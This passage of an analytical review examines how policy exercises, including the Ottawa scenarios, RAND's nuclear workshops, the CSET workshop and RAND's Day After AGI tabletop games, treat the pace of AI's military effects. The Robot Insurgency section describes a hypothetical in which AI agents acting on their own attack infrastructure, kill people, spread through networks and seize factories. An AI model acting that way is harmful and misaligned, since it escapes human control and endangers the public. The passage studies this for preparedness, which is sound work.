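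The scenarios also assumed in advance how quickly AI would affect military power. In those with controllable superintelligence, anyone who has it enjoys "effective omnipotence" over anyone who does not. Participants who accepted this could hardly conclude that a rival with superintelligence would be manageable. Some still objected when discussing an American monopoly, pointing out that supply chains, energy and costs would limit what a superintelligence could do, and that many global problems persist for lack of political will rather than ideas.

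The group discussing AI Stall worked from the opposite premise, that the technology had almost stopped improving, and still expected large changes. One participant said that adoption alone would "entirely change the national security landscape". They worried that security services would be too slow to notice the shift or to adopt the tools. This is close to the defense analysts' view.

Participants' views also depended heavily on whether the United States or China controlled the superintelligence, although the premise about the technology was the same in both cases. Those discussing American control named nuclear confrontation as the main risk, perhaps because a rival would attack before the gap grew too wide. They also debated whether a superintelligence might solve most of the world's problems. Those discussing Chinese control identified no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing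 that could possibly happen".

The organizers attribute remarks to "some" or "multiple" participants without giving numbers, so it is hard to tell how many held each view. They also updated the background paper before publishing it. In the published version of AI Stall, progress stops at about the level of 2026, which people meeting in March 2025 could not have discussed.

### The call to act now

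The organizers based their call for immediate preparation on the stakes rather than on a forecast. They wrote that having no plan would be irresponsible even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years were only 5 percent. One participant said that measures against a superintelligence would also protect against other catastrophes, just as wheelchair ramps also help people with baby carriages.

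The report divides policies into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most or all scenarios, and "necessary bets", which would matter most in one scenario. The no-regrets measures include strengthening computer systems against cyberattack and limiting AI's role in key military decisions. The bets include an enforceable moratorium on superintelligence, emergency "kill switches" and citizen defense brigades. Planners conventionally carry out the no-regrets measures and only prepare the bets. The organizers suggested that governments might have to implement both as soon as possible, and called the costs of acting now "relatively modest".

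The 5 percent argument works well for contingency plans and better cyber defenses. It is much weaker for the bets, because the organizers did not estimate what they would cost and some of them conflict. For example, the organizers recommend removing regulatory obstacles to speed up AI adoption in AI Stall, but joint international limits on adoption in Precarious Precipice. A government can't fully pursue both, and to choose between them it needs some view of which future is more likely, which a scenario exercise is not designed to provide.

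Precarious Precipice describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI agents complete tasks that take a human expert several hours or days, especially in fields such as coding. Systems available in 2026 can already do some software tasks of that length. This suggests that the scenario was too cautious about coding, though it does not show that superintelligence will follow by 2030.

### AGI's place before and after 2023

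AGI was a label on a chart in the American report of 2021 and one of five cases in the British scenarios of 2023. By 2025, the Ottawa organizers thought it would be too brief a stage to discuss. This change does not necessarily show that governments had adopted the AI-risk researchers' timetable, because the studies differed in scope. The Americans surveyed the whole world over twenty years, while the British and Canadians studied AI alone over five to seven, and a study devoted to AI would probably have said more about AGI in any year. Not every later exercise committed to a fast future either. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026), by the government foresight unit whose staff led two of the Ottawa discussion groups, offers four scenarios "not as predictions" but as a way to question assumptions.

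Comparing two editions of the same report would be a fairer test, but the edition of *Global Trends* due in 2025 never appeared. On August 20, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced a reorganization that her office said would shrink it by more than 40 percent (ODNI, 2025). She eliminated the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the series. In its *Fact Sheet*, ODNI accused the group of pushing a partisan agenda and said the 2025 draft violated professional standards of analysis, but gave no examples from it. Former officials gave *The New York Times* a different explanation, that the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Neither ODNI nor the former officials mentioned AI as a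 reason.

The 2021 edition therefore remains the latest. US intelligence agencies still publish an annual threat assessment. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major theme of the March 2026 edition, which also notes AI's use in combat. But ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) focuses on threats in the following year, and most of the dispute about when AGI might upset the military balance concerns later years.

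## Think-tank workshops at CNAS, CSET, RAND and elsewhere

Think tanks have produced much of the work that looks further ahead than an annual threat assessment. Some of their reports record a workshop, and others contain only the writers' own analysis. The two kinds look alike, with the same executive summaries and lists of recommendations, but they provide different evidence. A workshop report can show what a group of informed people thought, if the organizers recorded it well, while the value of the other kind depends entirely on its arguments.

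### From invitation to report

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) shows most of the steps. The federation, a policy research group, first chose a topic and a partner, the Future of Life Institute, which paid for the event. On September 18, 2025, they brought about 80 people to the US Capitol, including two members of Congress and experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The agenda covered how to define AGI, what warning signs to watch for, and which "no-regrets" actions the government could take.

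Participants received background papers in advance. In the paper for the first panel, Oliver Stephenson of the federation defined AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks, including AI research, at least as well as a skilled human. He also set out both sides of the dispute over how fast AI will change the world.

Participants spoke under a nonattribution rule. The organizers then summarized the discussion, added what they called a "curated interpretation", and drew up policy options that participants did not necessarily endorse. They published the report four months later. Its "About this report" page describes a different event, a June 2025 roundtable on AI and biology. This harmless mistake suggests that nobody checked the text very carefully before publication.

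The agenda also influenced the findings. The organizers asked about no-regrets actions and then reported "strong convergence" on the importance of such actions. Anyone who thought AGI was too distant to deserve attention would have had to challenge the question. The organizers mention that view in half a sentence and don't say whether anyone at the Capitol held it.

### How many people are "participants"?

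Suppose 12 of 80 people in a room speak in favor of early planning, two object and 66 say nothing. An organizer could write in good faith that "participants broadly agreed", though only 15 percent had spoken in favor. The 66 who said nothing may have agreed, or they may have been bored, unsure or reluctant to contradict a member of Congress. The report would use the same sentence for a seminar of 15 people, where those 12 speakers would be 80 percent of the room.

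The wording of a claim matters as much as the number of people who support it. Participants at the Capitol "broadly agreed" that more capable AI could pose significant risks to the economy, national security and global stability, even if the timing was uncertain, which almost anyone could accept. On timing, the Federation of American Scientists reported only that estimates "varied widely" and that several participants had noticed expert forecasts getting shorter. Publishing the numbers from an anonymous vote at the end of the day would have been much more informative.

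Panelists were skeptical of a Manhattan Project for AI, which the US-China commission had recommended ten months earlier. They said China was putting more weight on spreading AI through existing industries than on reaching AGI first, and that competitiveness might depend more on using AI widely than on having the most advanced model. This is close to the defense analysts' view, although the event's sponsor campaigns on extreme risks. The organizers did not say how many panelists shared it.

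### RAND and nuclear war

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on three workshops RAND held in May and June 2017 on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. The first, in Santa Monica, had 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers. The second, in San Francisco, had 19, of whom seven described their field as AI, five as national security, three as both and four as neither. The third, in Arlington, had 15, including officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department.

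The first group worked from four scenarios: Russia gains a clear advantage in strategic nuclear weapons, China reaches parity with the United States and Russia, Pakistan repels an Indian invasion with small nuclear weapons, and a collapsing North Korea attacks its neighbors. Participants filled in the details of each country's forces and looked for uses of AI. The workshop assumed that future weapons would resemble those already in development, because militaries buy slowly, but that AI could improve much faster. This was reasonable, but it partly decided in advance how quickly militaries would field new systems.

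In San Francisco, participants discussed whether AI could find and target the mobile missiles and submarines that a country relies on for retaliation. A subgroup made up mostly of nuclear-security experts concluded that it could. Another subgroup, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks (in which one AI system learns to produce fakes that fool another), disagreed and argued that states would be able to trick the tracking systems in a similar way. Two subgroups are too few to generalize from, but they show that knowing more about AI doesn't always mean expecting faster military change.

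The third workshop considered the same question, and its participants suggested attacking the sensors and communications that feed the AI. They reached no consensus on deception, possibly because most of them did not know the technical details; the people best able to explain those details had attended an earlier meeting.

Geist and Lohn's main finding was that participants "appeared to agree" that advanced AI could severely weaken nuclear stability and so raise the risk of war. They immediately added that participants disagreed on how or why, even within the same profession. Defense One's headline, *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), left out both the "appeared to" and the disagreement.

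Geist and Lohn sorted opinions into three camps but did not count how many participants held each view. "Complacents" thought the relevant tasks would remain too hard for AI. "Alarmists" thought AI might manage some of them but should have no part in nuclear war. "Subversionists" stressed that an enemy could hack or mislead the AI. Geist and Lohn admitted, as few organizers do, that their participants were not a neutral sample. They were probably more interested in AI safety than their colleagues were, so the workshops may have underrepresented the complacent view.

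They then set aside the two extreme futures, reasoning that little would change if AI stalled and that superintelligence would either save or destroy humanity, whatever happened to nuclear weapons. That reasoning leaves out the possibility that one state controls superintelligence and uses it against the others, which is the outcome that most worries today's AI-risk researchers who write about great-power rivalry. Eight years later, the Ottawa organizers made nearly the opposite choice of futures.

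The most useful point from these workshops is that a missile-tracking system can cause a crisis if the other side merely believes it works, and that a system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that does.

### Preventing accidental wars

OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on confidence-building measures, steps such as crisis hotlines that help rivals avoid misreading each other. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues published the proceedings in August 2023 as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. The 23 named authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, universities and think tanks, and some other participants chose to remain anonymous. One author, Andrew Lohn, had co-written RAND's nuclear report, so the two reports are not fully independent.

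After presentations and small-group discussions, participants proposed hotlines, shared reports of AI incidents, published descriptions of what models can do, labels for AI-generated content, joint testing and tabletop exercises, and shared data and evaluations. They preferred voluntary measures to treaties, partly because diplomats can revise voluntary measures as the technology changes. This reasoning assumes that AI will improve faster than governments can negotiate, but participants were not asked to estimate how fast it will improve.

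The proceedings record doubts as well as proposals. A hotline may fail when it is most needed, as in February 2023, when China's military refused a hotline call from the US defense secretary during the crisis over a Chinese spy balloon. Participants also left open what would count as an AI "incident". The proceedings exclude cyber risks on the grounds that they deserved a forum of their own. The autonomous hacking incidents of July and August 2026 have made that a large omission.

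### AI that automates AI research

The fastest forecasts depend on AI building better AI. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a closed day-and-a-half workshop on this possibility. It invited AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts from leading companies, government, academia and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) published the findings in *When AI Builds AI* the following January.

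Participants broadly agreed that a rapid "intelligence explosion" was possible and that governments should prepare for it, but they disagreed widely about how likely it was. Those with strong opinions expected either rapid progress toward superintelligence or slower progress that would level off while AI was still worse than people in some important areas.

Much of their disagreement was about bottlenecks. The slower view draws on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how far speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If AI does a share *p* of research work and does it *s* times as fast as people, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

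1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does 80 percent of the work 100 times as fast, research goes about 4.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would go only 5 times as fast, because people would still need the same time for the other 20 percent. If AI could do 99 percent of the work, the limit would be 100 times the current speed.

The slower group thinks the last 20 percent of the work, such as choosing what to investigate, may be of a different kind that AI will struggle with for a long time. The faster group thinks faster research will soon produce AI that can do it. Evidence that AI has reached 80 percent fits both views, so Toner and colleagues warned that new data might not settle the dispute in advance. They still wanted companies to disclose more, such as how they split research spending between staff and computing, and how far their internal models are ahead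 of public ones.

Participants also disagreed about what would happen in fields other than AI research. Some thought it self-evident that an AI able to do AI research could do many other things. Others thought it would need large amounts of new data for each field, or slow physical experiments in which each result determines the next test. If the second group is right, there will be a delay between automated AI research and its effects on the world, and governments could use that time to respond. The delay could be long for military AI because, for example, nobody can test a new way to hunt submarines entirely in software.

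This workshop gave a better account of the dispute than the forum at the Capitol did, because it explained why people who see the same evidence disagree. But its evidence on how companies use AI was mostly anecdotal and is now more than a year old. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They read the call as implying that full automation is close, and find empirical support for rapid progress toward it. Khan also helped to organize or draft CSET's report, so the 2026 paper is partly an update from the same people.

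### Reports without a workshop

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense think tank, presents its two reports on AI and US-China rivalry as their authors' analysis and does not attribute the findings to a workshop. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) sets out five ways that military AI could make war more likely. Many small improvements could add up to a Chinese advantage, and AI could also change decision-making and information, uncrewed weapons, surveillance, and command and communications. Armed forces were already developing these uses of AI or could foresee them.

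By August 2026 the subject had become AGI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether or when it will arrive, and uses "informed speculation" to work out what might follow. It considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. The paper argues that getting AGI first would not automatically make a country dominant. The country's government would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it might fail to turn the technology into power at all.

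This is mainly an argument about how fast AI will affect military power. The paper also recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from building AGI, which would need a similar premise.

Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) did similar work for RAND in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, on AI that can plan and carry out cyberattacks. They say its precise capabilities and timeline are unknown, and offer officials a list of questions for choosing among diplomatic, legal, financial and military responses. RAND credits the framework to its researchers and says that all its research reports are peer-reviewed. Reviewers can check whether such a framework makes sense, but they usually can't verify a report that participants in a closed workshop "seemed to agree".

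### Does the danger lie in the wait or in the race?

In 2025 RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned five papers on the race to AGI and published them under their authors' names. Readers of the volume, by Kreps and colleagues, can therefore see who disagrees with whom, but they cannot tell from five commissioned papers how common any view is.

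Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. Governments can't assess a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles, so they may assume the worst and build up or even attack. The longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate. Kreps would therefore prefer fast development, with enough openness for governments to follow one another's progress. She adds that AGI could make crises safer by, for instance, predicting how a rival would interpret a blockade.

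Miles Brundage thinks the AI race itself is the danger. He says companies that fear losing will cut corners on safety, and that they already do. By 2025 they typically gave outside testers days or weeks, whereas two years earlier some had held back finished models for many months. Brundage worries about "flash wars", in which automated systems escalate a clash before people can intervene, and about a country attacking because it thinks a rival's AI is about to make its defenses useless. He grants that procurement rules and caution may slow military use, but expects competition to make such delays intolerable.

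Kreps and Brundage disagree most over whether a fast race can also be open. Kreps assumes a moderate level of openness, while Brundage's examples suggest that pressure to win leaves less time for the testing that would show outsiders what a model can do. Kreps's main historical example also gives her little support. She attributes the crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962 to deep uncertainty, but the atomic bomb already existed throughout those years, and its arrival had not made the rivals' intentions clear.

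Kreps and Brundage also have very different timelines. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which leaves a long period of uncertainty that faster progress could shorten. If Brundage's forecast for 2027 is right, hurrying would save little time and risk a great deal. Much of their disagreement about danger thus comes from how fast they expect AI to improve. Brundage also expected AI to be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues still described the productivity gains from AI coding as unclear, which suggests that he was too early on coding, though perhaps not by much.

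James Fearon does not think either the wait for AGI or the race to build it will overturn nuclear deterrence. He worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or run propaganda campaigns that tear societies apart. Karl Mueller, a political scientist, is more concerned that a government might attack because it wrongly fears a disarming strike. To prevent this, he suggests protecting and hiding AI facilities, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance, for example by sharing technology. The threat of retaliation is the hardest to make credible, because a victim of sabotage or a cyberattack may not know who did it.

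Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a way to reduce the uncertainty without speeding up the race. They think ordinary arms control would not work because civilian and military AI are often the same, and inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets. They want leading states and companies to form a "cartel" that makes military AI recognizable, for instance through special hardware or digital watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to valuable markets. But a country that expected AGI to bring a decisive advantage would have a strong reason to stay out, or to join and cheat.

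## RAND's Day After AGI exercises

Whether a country would join such a cartel depends on whether its leaders think the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. RAND's researchers have watched officials and analysts debate this in a series of tabletop exercises called Day After AGI, in which most groups play the US president's senior advisers during an imagined AI crisis. The players disagreed, and their advice depended heavily on what each believed about AGI. The exercises are therefore more useful for understanding why people disagree about the pace of military AI than for predicting that pace.

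### Origins in nuclear and cyber crises

RAND first used the format to study the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Players faced a future nuclear crisis, dealt with its aftermath, and returned to the present, the "day before", to discuss what the government could still do about it. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, concluded among other things that the United States needed to work out the future role of its nuclear weapons and a long-term strategy toward proliferation.

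In January 1995 the US secretary of defense set up a board on information warfare, which includes attacks on the computer networks behind power supplies, banking and military communications. To support the board's work, RAND ran a new Day After exercise six times between January and June. Senior national-security officials and people from the telecommunications and information industries responded to a fictional war set around 2000, in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia and fought the United States and its allies. RAND used the sessions partly to survey opinion and find the main schools of thought and any points on which most players agreed.

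In *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) found no consensus on how serious the threat was. But they noticed that players almost always came to see the problem as harder during an exercise, as the researchers had themselves. The players may have learned how vulnerable the networks were. They may also have been reacting to hours spent on a vivid disaster, and because every group faced a disaster, the exercises cannot separate the two explanations. For the same reason, officials' views on AGI just after a Day After AGI exercise are a poor measure of what officials in general think.

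Some of the advice from 1995 still looks sound. The players widely agreed that one office close to the president should lead the response to such attacks, which made sense whether the threat proved moderate or grave. Congress created such an office, headed by a national cyber director, in 2021, although earlier presidents had already appointed advisers on the subject. The players were less able to predict how grave the threat would be. Some hoped that networks under constant attack would develop strong defenses on their own, which Molander and colleagues thought possible but not certain. Criminals have since shown that attackers need neither a large budget nor a state's backing, as the 1996 report warned, but no enemy has yet used such attacks to keep the United States out of a war.

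### How a session runs

The AGI exercises last two hours and need no preparation from the players, so RAND can easily repeat them with many groups. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the procedure in detail.

RAND invites 10 to 16 people based on their careers and knowledge. They usually play the National Security Council's Principals Committee, where cabinet secretaries and other top officials agree on advice for the president. The facilitator plays the national security adviser. Someone playing the treasury secretary should defend the Treasury's interests but does not have to imitate any real treasury secretary.

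In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. The players ask questions, discuss what the government should try to achieve, weigh options that their imaginary staff have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the players learn of new developments, which usually make the crisis worse. After another briefing and discussion, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their earlier advice. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand, as players did in the "day before" step of the nuclear exercises.

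RAND writes both turns in advance, and no control team decides what the players' advice would achieve. A group therefore gets the same bad news in the second turn whether its first-turn advice was excellent or terrible. This makes the sessions easier to compare, but they can't show which advice would work. Players also have little time to speak, since a two-hour session with 13 players would allow each about nine minutes, even without a briefing.

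The crisis usually takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, a period RAND chose because AI is improving quickly, in a world otherwise like today's. Robot Insurgency was set even sooner. Its first groups met in spring 2025, and the story began in late 2025 or early 2026. Players face a leap in AI with a government that has had almost no time to adapt.

Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts who watched it then sort the notes into key issues, capabilities and playbooks. If a player said she could not recommend striking back until she knew who attacked, the analysts would list the attacker's identity as a key issue. They might add a capability, such as a team that can quickly trace an AI system to its owner, and a playbook, meaning a plan for officials to follow once they identified the attacker. Notetakers also write down needs that players only imply, which leaves a good deal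 to the analysts' judgment. Smith and colleagues do not mention having two analysts sort the same notes separately, which would be a simple way to check how much the findings depend on who sorts the notes.

RAND uses crises because it thinks the effects of AGI could be very large but are too uncertain for the government to handle mainly through laws and policies made in advance. It expects policy to develop in response to particular incidents, so it wants officials to have plans ready. This argument is strongest if AI advances quickly. If armed forces need decades to absorb AI, as many defense analysts expect, governments will have more time to learn from small failures and write ordinary rules.

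### Two Moonshots

The scenario most relevant to military power concerns a race with China. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies say that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company that has crossed a performance threshold it claims represents AGI asks for direct government support.

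Players first had to decide whether to believe these claims. China's timetable implied that AGI was possible within a year, and the American company had an obvious interest in exaggerating what it had built. Players wanted the government to understand advanced AI at home and abroad well enough to judge such claims for itself. They also wanted an agreed way for officials to work with AI companies as the technology became more powerful.

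They then debated what was holding American companies back. Many players recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also saw ways to give the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Some of these measures were poorly suited to the crisis. Relaxing energy rules adds no electricity until someone builds a power plant, which often takes longer than the 12 months China had allowed itself. The government could share classified data sooner, but it would be doing so partly because of a claim it could not yet check.

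Players disagreed most sharply about what AGI would do for the country that had it. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage called for a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures to carry out. Players' views on the size and nature of the advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might speed up American AI but make relations with China less stable in a crisis.

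How players defined AGI affected how much time they thought they had. Suppose two players hear the company's announcement. One takes AGI to mean a system that will soon improve itself far beyond human ability. She thinks that if the company is right, a delay of a few weeks could decide who dominates the next century, so she recommends emergency powers and immediate support. The other takes it to mean software that does office and laboratory work as well as a competent person. He expects the armed forces to need years to make use of it, so he recommends testing the company's claim before doing anything that might alarm China. Both accept the same news about what the system can do, but they disagree about fielding pace and effect pace.

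Players' advice also depended on how much they worried about AI safety. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who stressed the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Someone could therefore believe AGI would be enormously powerful and still oppose racing for it, if they thought neither country could control the result.

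Predd and colleagues trace the recommendations to these beliefs, but players' policy preferences could also have shaped the beliefs they expressed. A player who had long wanted a tougher policy toward China might emphasize first-mover advantage because it supports that policy. RAND could test this by telling some groups that the leader's advantage will last and others that China will catch up within months. If the advice hardly changed, the belief was probably not the reason for it.

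Players also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a durable first-mover advantage. That is much harder than checking the company's claim, which officials could do in days or weeks by testing its system on difficult problems. Whether the system's owner would gain a lasting military lead also depends on how fast the armed forces could use it, how soon China would catch up and whether nuclear deterrence would survive. Brundage and Fearon, writing for RAND the same year without the time pressure of a crisis, gave very different answers about how quickly AGI could disrupt military power.

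### Robot Insurgency

This RAND scenario combines a huge cyberattack with a loss of control over AI. In the first turn, attackers take over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that run water and power supplies. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the government learns that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's networks and have begun to seize factories, for reasons nobody understands.

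RAND ran the scenario four times, mostly with analysts rather than current or former officials. In every run, the players' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that would preferably include China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while cooperating closely with it, so a wrong guess in the first turn could have made the second turn much worse.

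Many of the players' concerns resemble those of the players in 1995.

| Problem | Information warfare, 1995 (Molander and colleagues) | Robot Insurgency, 2025 (Smith and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the attacker | The United States might not know who was attacking, or even that an attack was under way | Players wanted a way to trace an AI attack quickly |
| Shutting systems down | Players broadly agreed that it would not be an effective defense, and some doubted it was possible | Players in every run wanted to do it, but doubted that the government could |
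| Keeping essential services running | A protected minimum of networks and procedures | Backups for finance, food, health care and other services |
| Working with companies | Close coordination with the industry that builds the networks | Arrangements with AI companies and with the makers and owners of connected machines |
| Working with other countries | Sharing defenses with key allies | Rapid cooperation, including a private channel to China |

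These similarities suggest that much of the advice would apply to any severe cyberattack. Being able to trace attacks and restore its power grid would help a government against Russian hackers as well as runaway AI, whether or not AGI was close. Players' support for these measures is therefore weak evidence of how soon they expect AGI.

In the second turn, players faced problems that had no counterpart in 1995. They wanted to understand the AI's goals and find a way to communicate with it. They also wanted to fight back but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks the government would need to coordinate a response. Two groups discussed what the public should do. Some players thought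 civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the AI had spread so far. RAND had decided how far it would spread before the exercise began, so the players' pessimism is not evidence that a real AI could spread that far. Their opinion that the US government is poor at shutting down connected machines is better evidence, because it concerns the government as it is now. Some of the players had worked in government for years, although they may have known little about the machines.

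In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI attacks would require AI defenses, and they wanted a plan for continuing AI research during an attack. A government that followed this advice would be rushing to deploy new AI during a crisis caused by AI. It might have no alternative, but it would have very little time to test what it deployed.

### Biology, business and Europe

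RAND has since extended the series to other dangers and other players. It published results from six runs of the Cyber Surprise scenario in March 2026 and from ten runs of Viral Uplift in April. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report that 119 people took part in the ten runs, including senior government officials, analysts and specialists. They faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI, while several states and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons.

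Players disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. There is a similar dispute over military AI. If AI only makes skilled teams somewhat faster, governments can concentrate on the few groups that have such teams. But watching known groups will not be enough if AI lets almost anyone make a dangerous virus, and restricting the AI models then becomes more attractive. Players also debated whether to focus on known groups or restrict the models, what should trigger retaliation, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

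The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. A system that spots unusual infections early would also help against a natural outbreak, so players could agree on it without deciding what role AI had played. They also wanted better intelligence on who was acquiring biological weapons.

In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) consider what companies and civil society could do if governments act too slowly. They drew on published research, interviews and observations from five RAND tabletop exercises. They recommend, for example, that companies using AI put a named executive in charge of its risks, and that insurers and large customers demand evidence of safety. They also suggest that employers and unions could help workers retrain. The study assumes, without testing, that AI is advancing faster than governments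 can regulate it. It also has little to do with armed forces, except that private companies build most of the AI militaries might use.

RAND Europe took the format to Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safety limits that anyone could download and modify. The government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer but had no such influence over the new model.

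*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that players debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding, and wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. Players also found it awkward to act against FlowGPT's developer, because doing so meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product, and it might damage a company the government considered strategically important.

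The European players had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. The Two Moonshots players had a similar problem with the American company's claim to have reached AGI, and the Robot Insurgency players noted that most AI experts work in private companies. Players wanted independent experts in government, which is unsurprising because RAND wrote these difficulties into two of the scripts. But the need for such experts does not depend on any particular forecast, since officials who doubt that AGI is near would also want to know when a company is exaggerating.

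### Preparedness and prediction

The program has grown quickly. Rich Girven, who works on it at RAND, wrote in October 2025 that the team had run exercises 52 times over the previous year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That is about 13 players per two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, a web page online in August 2026, gives the total as "hundreds". The reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise and Viral Uplift together cover 26 runs, so outsiders can examine the findings from only a small share of the program.

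Girven says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's choice of scenarios is consistent with this. RAND included a scenario about losing control of AI because people often describe the potential harm as very large, while admitting that nobody knows what form it might take. RAND did not estimate how likely such a loss of control was.

This distinction is easily lost when other people describe the exercises. In November 2025, a newsletter covered Robot Insurgency under the title "Are we ready for a rogue AI attack? We should be". Its weekly digest, *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12* (2025), introduced the exercise with the words "Red Alert". The summary was fair, making clear that RAND had imagined the attack and explaining why not knowing the attacker would be such a problem. But someone who read only the title and the alert could easily conclude that RAND had found evidence of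 a coming attack.

RAND's wording can also mislead. RAND calls each scenario a "signpost on a path to a transformative AI future", which could make an invented crisis sound like a stage the world is expected to pass through. Girven calls the discussions "a growing empirical base" on how people reason about AGI and says they reveal how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. The discussions are evidence of how these players reasoned, but judging the quality of their decisions would require a standard for a good decision, which the Robot Insurgency report does not provide. Small details also change in retelling. In the Two Moonshots report, American intelligence agencies discover China's decision, whereas in Girven's summary China announces it, which would leave players with much less doubt that the program exists.

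RAND plans to run Robot Insurgency again with changes, such as letting players identify the attacker quickly or assuming that the government has already invested in protecting critical infrastructure. If players then agreed sooner or avoided a confrontation with China, that would be some evidence that the investment was worthwhile. For a fair comparison, RAND would have to keep the rest of the script the same. It made small changes to the story and the options between the first four runs to sharpen the discussion. That is reasonable when exploring a new problem, but it makes it harder to tell why groups gave different advice.

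## How game designers and referees set the speed of AI progress

In RAND's exercises, players cannot change how fast AI advances, because the staff wrote both turns beforehand. In a wargame, players can speed up or slow down AI progress by funding research, sabotaging a rival or signing a treaty, but the designers decide in advance how much most of these moves can achieve, and referees decide the rest during play. If a game ends with superintelligence in 2029, that result may mostly reflect how fast its designers believe AI will advance.

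They can build those beliefs into a game through its opening premise, the length of its turns, its technology track and its adjudication.

The opening premise sets how advanced AI is when play begins. RAND's Day After AGI exercises, for example, usually place a leap in AI only 12 to 18 months in the future. A premise can also cover a single weapon. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop wargame to include remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles, which let them compare how the two types would perform in a small battle. The comparison may help an army choose between them, but it depends on the statistics the researchers assigned and doesn't indicate when either type will be ready.

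Each turn in a game represents a period of imagined time. If AI can advance only one step per turn and AGI is five steps away, reaching AGI will take at least two and a half years with six-month turns and at least ten years with two-year turns. A player who expects AGI within three years cannot act on that belief in the slower game.

The technology track lists the steps AI research must complete and the odds of completing each one. Adjudication is how referees decide everything the rules leave open, such as whether a cyberattack on a rival's laboratory delays it by a month or a year.

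### A track with five levels

Imagine a game of six turns with a track of five levels, the highest of which is AGI. A team starts below level one. It throws dice each turn to see whether its research moves up, and it can never gain more than one level at a time. To reach AGI, it needs at least five successes in six throws. If the chance of success on each throw is *p*, the chance of reaching AGI is

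6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶.
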